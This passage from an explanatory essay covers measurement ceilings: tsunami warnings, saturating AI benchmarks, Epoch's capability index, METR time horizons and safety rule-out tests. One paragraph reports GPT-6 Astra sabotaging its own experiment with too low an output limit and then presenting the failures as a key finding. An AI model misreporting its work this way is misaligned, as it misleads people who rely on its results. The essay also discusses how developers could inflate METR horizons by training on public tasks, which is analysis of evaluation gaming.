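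These warnings were not clearly excessive, though. The waves of 1.4 metres in Japan and 1.12 metres in Chile were within the Pacific centre's forecast of 1 to 3 metres, and Williamson points out that even small waves from distant earthquakes can be dangerous. Ecuador is a better example of a high forecast. A message in the McCreery presentation warned of waves of more than 3 metres on some Ecuadorian coasts, but the highest reading the National Weather Service lists for the country is 1.04 metres, in the Galápagos. Even this comparison is uncertain, because a gauge may miss the highest wave on a coast.

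In 2011, many residents discounted the forecast because earlier ones had been too high, which is better evidence for the loss of trust. A policy of starting with high estimates could make residents more likely to discount forecasts.

Whether the rule is worthwhile depends largely on the number of false alarms per giant earthquake. Suppose, for illustration, that 75 percent of people leave in time after a low first forecast, and 95 percent after a warning of a "Huge" tsunami. Suppose also that each false alarm reduces the response to the next such warning by a twentieth. After n false alarms, the share who leave is

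0.95 × 0.95ⁿ.

This is 77 percent after four false alarms and 74 percent after five, so the rule saves more people only if there are at most four false alarms per giant earthquake. If each false alarm reduces the response by only a fiftieth, the limit rises to 11. Nobody has measured these percentages for the new warnings, and the calculation leaves out accidents during unnecessary evacuations.

The agency limits false alarms by using the rule only when it doubts the magnitude. Mj is within its reliable range for most earthquakes near Japan, so such cases should be rare. The wording may also help protect trust, because the agency can replace "Huge" with a lower figure after 15 minutes without withdrawing a specific height. For an earthquake close to Japan, the first waves may arrive before that update. People on the nearest coast then have to decide whether to leave based on the first warning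 alone.

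## AI benchmarks whose scores approach the maximum

AI benchmark scores level off gradually, as earthquake magnitude scales do. Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Well before a model reaches 100 percent, each further improvement in ability adds less to the score, so steady progress looks like a slowdown.

### How a percentage score compresses progress

Researchers often describe the relation between ability and score with the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, write it as

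score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is the slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The table shows what happens as capability rises in equal steps, with α = 1. The last column assumes a benchmark of 200 questions and divides each gain by its standard error, the typical size of the random error in a difference between two scores. A gain of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance.

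| Capability minus difficulty | Score | Gain over the previous step | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | – |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points | 4.9 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points | 3.9 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points | 2.6 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99% | 1 point | 1.0 |

The final step removes 63 percent of the model's remaining errors but raises the score by only one point, which a 200-question test can't reliably detect. An evaluator would need about 730 questions to tell the last two models apart, compared with about 30 for the first two.

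If O is the odds of a right answer, the score is O/(1 + O), which has the same form as the reading of a non-paralyzable Geiger counter. An analyst can recover the odds from a score s in the same way, with O = s/(1 − s), but this correction also magnifies small errors near the maximum. If capability is measured as ln O, an error of one percentage point changes the estimate by 0.04 at a score of 50 percent, and by 0.4 to 0.7 at 98 percent, depending on the direction of the error.

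### Wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

A perfect model can't score 100 percent on a test that marks some right answers wrong. Suppose a share e of the questions on a four-option test have the wrong answer in the key, and the model finds the true answer with probability p. On a question with a wrong key, it gets a point only if it makes the same mistake as the key. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, then

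score = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)/3.

If 5 percent of the answers in the key are wrong (e = 5 percent), a perfect model scores 95. A model that scores 93 finds the true answer 97.9 percent of the time, and about 70 percent of its apparent errors are due to mistakes in the key. Someone who took 100 as the ceiling would underestimate the model's capability by 1.2 units on the scale above.

Ho and colleagues note that some benchmarks have high error rates, which limit the score a model can reach. Errors in automated grading have the same effect. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified runs automated tests on each solution. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI finding that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. Scores on such a benchmark can stall while the models keep improving.

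If evaluators know roughly how many answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, they can treat a score above the resulting ceiling as a warning sign. A model that scores 98 percent on a test where 5 percent of the key is wrong has probably learned some of the wrong answers.

### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 16,000 questions on academic and professional subjects, was for years the standard measure of a language model's knowledge. When the test appeared in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In March 2023 OpenAI reported 86.4 percent for GPT-4. That left only 13.6 points, so no later model could repeat the 42.5-point gain, however much better it was.

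Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, in a paper of the same name, to restore room for scores to rise. It used much harder questions from many disciplines, and the best model at the time scored 8 percent. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 53 percent, the highest score recorded up to then, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 74.2 percent with tools in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

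These figures aren't directly comparable, because tools can raise a score without any change in the underlying model. Fable 5 also refused to answer 9 percent of the questions. If the graders counted those refusals as wrong, the highest score it could have received was 91 percent, and it correctly answered 58 percent of the questions it attempted.

Even so, the new test will soon saturate too. Taken at face value, the rise from 8 to 74.2 percent is 3.5 units on the logistic scale with α = 1. Another 3.5 units would bring the score to 99 percent, if the answer key were perfect. The same progress would then add 25 points instead of 66, and a chart of the scores would show a sharp slowdown.

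Some newer tests leave less room for higher scores. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how models cope with unfamiliar environments, and 100 percent on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. OpenAI says the last two results are at the limit of what those tests can measure.

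ARC-AGI-3 also measures how many actions a model needs, which can still differ between two models that both complete every level. The circuit in a radiation meter that measures the current through the detector after the count rate has stopped rising serves the same purpose. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, the organization behind the test, says in the announcement that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels.

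### How quickly benchmarks saturate

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) collected data on 3,765 benchmarks for computer vision and language. A large fraction approached saturation quickly. Progress often came in unforeseen bursts, so scores that were far below the maximum could suddenly approach it.

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 language benchmarks in more detail and found that 29 had high or very high saturation. They define saturation as the loss of a benchmark's power to tell the best models apart. For each benchmark, they take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divide it by its standard error to get a ratio R. Their index is

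S = exp(−R²),

which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the random error. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. If the best model scores 95 percent on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 93, using 100 effective questions gives a standard error of 3.4 points for the gap and an index of 0.70, just inside the "high" category. Using all 10,000 questions gives an index of practically zero. When the researchers tried the full number of questions, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five categories, although their order hardly changed. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

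The index also does not measure how high the scores are. A benchmark on which five models all score 40 percent would count as saturated, though it may be too hard for all of them. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and accept that it is often difficult to distinguish from saturation.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, but the trend was not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. The sample may understate the effect of age because it included only benchmarks with reasonably current leaderboards, and developers have little reason to keep reporting scores on a test that every new model passes.

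Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, as the calculation with 200 and 730 questions suggests. Those written by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that privacy doesn't help.

How long a test lasts also depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models begin to pass nearly all of them at about the same time, and the slope α is steep. Scores rise from 10 to 90 percent over 4.4/α units of capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, so that rise would take eight years on a benchmark with α = 1 and two years on one with α = 4.

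### Linking many tests on one scale

A chain of overlapping benchmarks can measure models from GPT-3 to the present on one scale, which no single percentage score can do. Suppose a model scores 88 percent on an easy test and 12 percent on a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1. The model is then two units above the easy test and two below the hard one, so the hard test is four units more difficult. A stronger model that scores 73 percent on the hard test is one unit above it and five above the easy test. It would score only 11 points higher than the first model on the easy test, but it is three units higher on the linked scale.

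Scores on the two tests can be linked through the model that took both. TEPCO could have linked readings from the two radiation meters at Fukushima in the same way, by using both at a spot where the radiation level was within their ranges.

Ho and colleagues applied this method to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which contribute little to the links between benchmarks. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores at once. Since the formula depends only on differences, the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. They fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

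The next table uses their capability estimates. The WinoGrande column gives the scores their formula implies, and the last column gives the scores it implies for an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

| Model | Estimated capability | Implied score on WinoGrande | Implied score on a harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85% | 5% |
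| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89% | 16% |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

GPT-5 scores only ten points higher than GPT-4 on WinoGrande. On the harder test, GPT-4 and GPT-4o both score very low and nearly the same, while o3 and GPT-5 are clearly different. The linked scale uses each test in the range where it distinguishes well between models.

This can reverse the impression that saturated scores give. Ho and colleagues found that progress in their data sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, whereas anyone watching WinoGrande alone would have seen the gains shrink. The evidence for the acceleration is not strong, because the method also reported accelerations in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none. But the estimated capabilities correlate well with METR's time horizon, a separate measure based on the length of the tasks models can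 complete.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies the same approach to continually updated data and uses larger numbers. Like moment magnitude, it has no built-in upper limit. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's previous high of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*).

### When no hard test is left

An open-ended scale still needs tests hard enough to measure the most capable models. If a model gets every task right on every benchmark in the index, its reading is off-scale, even though the index can in principle return any number.

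A search for the best-fitting capability then has no natural stopping point, because raising the estimate always brings the predicted score a little closer to 100. Ho and colleagues add a penalty for large values to their calculation. The penalty would produce a finite answer in such a case, but that answer would depend on the strength of the penalty more than on the model. The same difficulty arises in any method that converts scores into log-odds, the logarithm of O, because a score of 100 percent has infinite odds. The analyst has to replace it with something slightly lower. Choosing 99.9 percent puts the model 6.9 units above the test's difficulty at a slope of 1, and choosing 99.99 percent puts it 9.2 above. Epoch's index is sensitive to this choice, according to Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. ("Clipped" here means that the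 analyst lowers the score on purpose.)

Adding harder tests solves this only after a delay. Few models score well on a new, very hard benchmark, so most of its scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, which makes its difficulty hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. In December 2025 they judged the hardest ones, including the top tier of FrontierMath, to be well beyond the best models. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on that tier less than a year later. A test can therefore measure the best models well for only a short time between being too hard and too easy.

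Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian calculation, which combines the scores with prior assumptions and gives a probability for each possible capability level. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. This is more informative than a ranking alone, but the prior assumptions affect the estimates most where the tests give the least information, including at the top of the scale.

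The published scores have also changed. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166, three points below the figure in the newsletter. That difference is more than half of Fable 5.2's lead over Astra.

A perfect score can also overstate a model's reliability. A model that succeeds 97 percent of the time would still pass all 100 tasks of a test about once in 20 attempts. So 100 out of 100 doesn't show that a model never fails, even at tasks like those on the test, and it shows even less about tasks the test leaves out.

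### Scores that are too high

Unlike an off-scale reading on a radiation meter, a high benchmark score may not be a lower bound of the true value. If the questions or answers have leaked into a model's training data, the model can recall answers it couldn't have worked out, and its score overstates its ability.

Suppose 30 percent of the questions have leaked and a model answers all of those correctly. If it would normally score p, it now scores

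0.3 + 0.7p.

Suppose some of a benchmark's questions leak into the training data, raising one model's score from 60 percent to 72 and another's from 80 to 86. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 14. Leaks can therefore make a benchmark look saturated before the models have mastered it. The scores bunch near the top because the models have memorized answers, and they would fall on a new test of the same difficulty.

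Training towards a test can have a similar effect without any leak. Developers can see which types of question appear and train models on similar ones. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated optimization against a fixed target explains why older benchmarks tend to be more saturated, but their data can't separate this from genuine progress. They also cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark's source code during training. This exposure pushed scores up, although faulty tests in the benchmark also held them down.

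Combining benchmarks on one scale doesn't remove inflation. If developers train mainly for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, scores on many tests rise together, and so does the index. A single number also hides models' different strengths. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version.

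### Equal scores and unequal work

Epoch AI has compared its index with how well models do the work of its own staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff gave models some of their regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent.

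The models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so they weren't necessarily two-thirds of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues write that a person who submitted any of this work would have had to redo or revise it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

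Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the index. Those two were roughly tied on the index, but Fable 5.2 led by 17 points on Epoch's tasks. In October, by contrast, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had tied on the tasks, although Epoch's new method gives a 99 percent probability that Astra is the more capable of the two.

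A small set of tasks from one organization isn't enough to show how well the index predicts useful work in general. Some of the 17 points may reflect the particular tasks or the graders' taste. But both models scored below the index's maximum, so its ceiling can't explain the mismatch. A more likely reason is that most benchmarks contain tasks that are easy to grade, while the models did worst on open-ended work that required judgement. A harder benchmark of the same kind would raise the ceiling but still wouldn't cover open-ended work.

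Scores on Epoch's own test will also need careful interpretation as models improve. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps a test difficult, but it lowers the average score. If a model scores 100 percent on one task and 60 percent on each of five others, its average is 67 percent with the mastered task and 60 percent without it. Evaluators who keep removing mastered tasks could record a flat score for years while models master one task after another.

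## METR's time horizon when models outgrow the tasks

Like Epoch AI's capability index, the time horizon used by METR, a research non-profit, has no maximum. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. But METR can test models only on the tasks it has built, and by early 2026 the best models could do most of them.

### How METR measures a horizon

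METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, using 170 tasks that take people from seconds to many hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people timed on these tasks are professionals with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models.

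The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded, so times of 2 hours and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. For 29 percent of the tasks in the later, larger suite, METR had no valid human times, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

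Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t))),

where t is the length of the task and h is the model's horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent. The slope β is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. It averaged roughly 0.6 on the original suite, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). This is the same curve that relates capability to benchmark scores, with human working time as the measure of difficulty.

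A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and models usually finish several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

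### Beyond the longest task

Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours and a model passes 90 percent of them. Its odds of success at that length are 9 to 1, so its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, they reach zero, a 50 percent chance of success, after 2.2/0.6 or about 3.7 doublings. The horizon is then about 200 hours. If the log-odds fall by 1.0 per doubling, the horizon is about 73 hours. The table repeats the calculation for other pass rates.

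| Pass rate on 16-hour tasks | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 60% | 26 hours | 21 hours |
| 80% | 79 hours | 42 hours |
| 90% | 203 hours | 73 hours |
| 95% | 480 hours | 123 hours |
| 100% | No upper limit | No upper limit |

The model in this example never attempted a task longer than 16 hours. The slope comes from its results on shorter tasks, and the calculation assumes that the slope stays the same for longer ones. Engineers at Three Mile Island had the same difficulty above 2,500°F, where the calibration data for their thermocouples ended.

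The pass rate on the longest tasks is also uncertain because there are few of them. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's later suite take people 16 hours or longer. With a slope of 0.6, passing three of five 16-hour tasks implies a horizon of 26 hours, passing four implies 79 hours, and passing all five sets no upper limit on the horizon.

METR's actual estimates are steadier than this because it fits the curve to tasks of every length at once. But this gives easy tasks a surprising influence on the estimate. In March 2026, METR took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better.

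A few failures on very easy tasks raise a strong model's estimated time horizon. A steep curve predicts almost no such failures, so they push the fit towards a gentler slope, and a gentler curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.4 instead of the usual 0.6. When METR gave all models the same slope, Opus 4.6's horizon came to just over 8 hours. That version predicted results on unseen tasks better than any other method METR tried, which is a good reason to prefer the lower figure.

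### The suite runs out

METR released version 1.1 of its suite on January 29, 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, leaving 228 in the suite. The number of tasks at least 8 hours long rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of these, one fewer than before. The other lengths were estimates.

The additions helped for a while. The upper end of the 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR acknowledged at the time that the latest models already failed relatively few of the new tasks, and its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes the expanded suite as "now nearly saturated".

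| Date in 2026 | Model | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29 | Claude Opus 4.5, re-measured on version 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| February 20, corrected March 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| May 8 | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | "At least 16 hours" | 8.5–55 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who had recently joined METR, wrote that capability levels in this range were very hard to tell apart. The March correction removed a penalty in METR's calculation that had made every curve slightly too shallow. It lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older ones.

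The interval stretches much further above 12 hours than below it because of how METR calculates it. METR redraws its tasks at random, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again each time. If a model fails only one of five very long tasks, a redraw of those five omits the failure (4/5)⁵, or about 33 percent, of the time. In those redraws, little limits how long the estimated horizon can be. METR has many more short tasks, and they constrain the lower end of the interval much better.

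When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Metavert gives the horizon as "at least 16 hours", which suggests a lower bound, but the interval it gives, shown in the table, extends down to 8.5 hours, so the true horizon could be shorter than 16.

The interval for Mythos Preview also lies entirely within the one for Opus 4.6, but METR may still be able to tell the two models apart. A METR researcher, replying to the critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, pointed out that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, which all the models share. An unrepresentative set of tasks can shift every model's horizon in the same direction without changing how the models rank.

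### Errors in both directions

Unlike an off-scale radiation meter, which reads too low, a nearly saturated task suite may give a time horizon that is too high, because the analyst extends the fitted curve beyond most of the data.

Noise in the task lengths is one likely source of upward error. METR estimated in March that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks therefore rank among the longest because their recorded times were too high. If a task recorded as 20 hours really takes 12, a model that passes it is credited with completing a 20-hour task.

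To estimate how much this matters, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7.6 hours, 36 percent below the standard estimate. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60 percent for the top models. A cruder check, which counted every task over 8 hours as exactly 8, lowered the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15 percent.

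| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | Horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
| One slope for all models | Just over 8 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours |

Every change in the table lowers the estimate, by more than half in the last row. But METR averages only the successful human times, which makes tasks look shorter than they are and the estimate too low. An attempt abandoned after ten hours is a censored observation, because finishing would have taken more than ten hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between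 human workers would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR considers the choice of tasks more important than any of these analysis decisions. There are only about 230 tasks, so the kinds that happen to be common at a given length strongly influence the time horizon estimate, which is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction as a result.

### Whether new tasks changed the trend

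METR's best-known finding is the speed at which horizons double. Version 1.1 shortened the doubling time for recent models but not the long-run one:

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two columns agree in the first row partly because METR did not run the oldest models on the new suite and used their old estimates in both. The difference since 2023 is more informative. With a doubling time of 165 days, the time horizon grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, and with 131 days it grows by a factor of 6.9.

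METR could trace this change because it remeasured 14 models on the new suite. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. Lower early points and higher late ones make the trend steeper. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but that had a relatively small effect. It concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

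So the suite altered the measured trend but did not create it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster recent progress on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. If every task is twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks, for example because METR assigned stronger workers to the harder ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

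However, each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for models rises with the time it takes humans. The relation was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but part of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to about half an hour may have required relatively little improvement.

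In November 2026 METR published results from new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. In coding and optimization, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

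The 27-hour figure and the 16-hour figure from May come from different tasks, and the May figure was already at the edge of what METR could measure. Putting them on the same chart would misleadingly suggest a sharp slowdown, with a doubling time of about eight and a half months, more than twice as long as the one METR reports.

Cotra's forecast shows how much a saturated task suite can confuse a careful reader. In January she predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026 (20th percentile 15, 80th percentile 40). When Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, if the new tasks measure the same thing as the old ones.

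The update also includes work that a program can't easily grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, but the 27-hour horizon applies only to checkable ones.

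### The cost of longer tasks

The critics in *You're gonna need a bigger boat* asked why METR didn't simply add more tasks that take between 16 hours and 5 days. Money is part of the answer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* works out the cost of human timing for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people per task. They would need

50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours

of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars before anyone paid for designing the tasks. Failed attempts would add to this.

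The human working time needed to set task lengths also grows as fast as the models' time horizons. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. A suite that is just long enough today would need tasks ten times as long next year, for example 320 hours instead of 32. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take 32,000 hours. Each person would need eight full working weeks for a single task, which is more than half the horizon's doubling time.

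More money would not solve everything. METR's staff replied that several researcher-years had gone into the existing human timings, which are still incomplete, and that most work lasting more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained. A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. It needs tasks more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

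In April 2026 METR announced early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark of much longer tasks, built with Epoch AI, in which models rebuild existing programs. The METR researcher said that models seemed to have partly saturated the new tasks while they were still in development, and that the tasks were less representative of the work in the main suite. Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which the benchmark's developers believed would take a human engineer weeks. Even two working weeks is 80 hours, above that model's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This doesn't contradict the interval, because a model can succeed at one very long task and still fail most others of that length.

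METR is exploring cheaper methods, such as training AI judges to estimate how long a task would take a person. Its staff thought it plausible that they could one day tell whether AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours.

### Gaming, accuracy and real work

*How to game the METR plot* criticizes the large conclusions drawn from only 14 tasks. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time of the first version. The model passed about 60 percent of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because it passed none lasting two to four hours. A developer who wanted a higher figure could focus on a few tasks in the range that matters most.

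Solutions to 34 of METR's 228 tasks are public. Without those tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon drops from 12 hours to 7.2, whereas most models' horizons change by only 5 to 10 percent. Almost all of the drop comes from the five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 passed one of these tasks in every attempt, while its predecessor had never passed it.

This isn't evidence that Anthropic gamed the test. The company told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized information about the RE-Bench tasks. The model also did well on other optimization problems. But a developer that trained on five such tasks could apparently raise a model's horizon by around two-thirds, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from real progress.

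The complaint that a horizon adds little to an ordinary accuracy score has a mathematical basis. If all models share one slope, the best-fitting horizon is the one at which the expected weighted number of passes equals the actual weighted number. Two models with the same weighted pass rate then have the same horizon, whichever tasks they passed. Fitting a separate slope for each model takes into account which tasks each model passed, but it made METR's predictions worse.

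The horizon therefore ranks models almost exactly as accuracy would. Its advantage is that it is measured in human time, so a horizon of five hours keeps roughly the same meaning on a new suite if the human timings are comparable, whereas a score of 80 percent can't be interpreted the same way once the tasks change. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty for models fairly well across the suite, despite the flat stretch.

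A larger objection is that even an accurate horizon on METR's tasks is a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Using Epoch's capability index, he reconstructs an 80 percent success horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1. That horizon is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which must therefore be about 12 minutes.

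Part of that gap comes from the reconstruction. METR's highest measured horizon in November was 27 hours at 50 percent success. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon at 80 percent is about a fifth as long, or 5.4 hours. That is still 27 times OpenAI's figure, so Naam's argument still holds, though with a much smaller ratio. Naam also discusses the objection that some requests inside the companies may have been impossible for anyone to complete.

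METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work. They come with complete instructions and a definite test of success, and they require no knowledge of earlier conversations or a company's code. METR compares a two-hour task in its suite to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might finish the same work much sooner.

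## Safety decisions that rest on tests models now pass

AI developers also use capability tests to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards before release. For years they could justify lighter safeguards by showing that a model failed certain tests, but they lose that justification once models pass them.

### What a failed test rules out

A developer can't test a model by asking people to build a biological weapon with its help, so it gives the model an easier, harmless test instead, such as questions about laboratory technique. This works as a rule-out test if every model capable of the dangerous task would also pass the easier one, because a model that fails the easier test then can't do the dangerous task.

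Many developers publish safety frameworks that specify in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without adequate safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

A pass doesn't prove that a model has the dangerous ability, because a harmless model may pass too. Suppose that before the test an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass 98 percent of the time. The chance the evaluator should assign after a pass then depends on how often harmless models pass.

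| Share of harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 69% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 18% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 11% |
| 98% | 10% | 10% |

As models improve, the test moves down the table. In the last row, the result gives the evaluator no information to update their beliefs.

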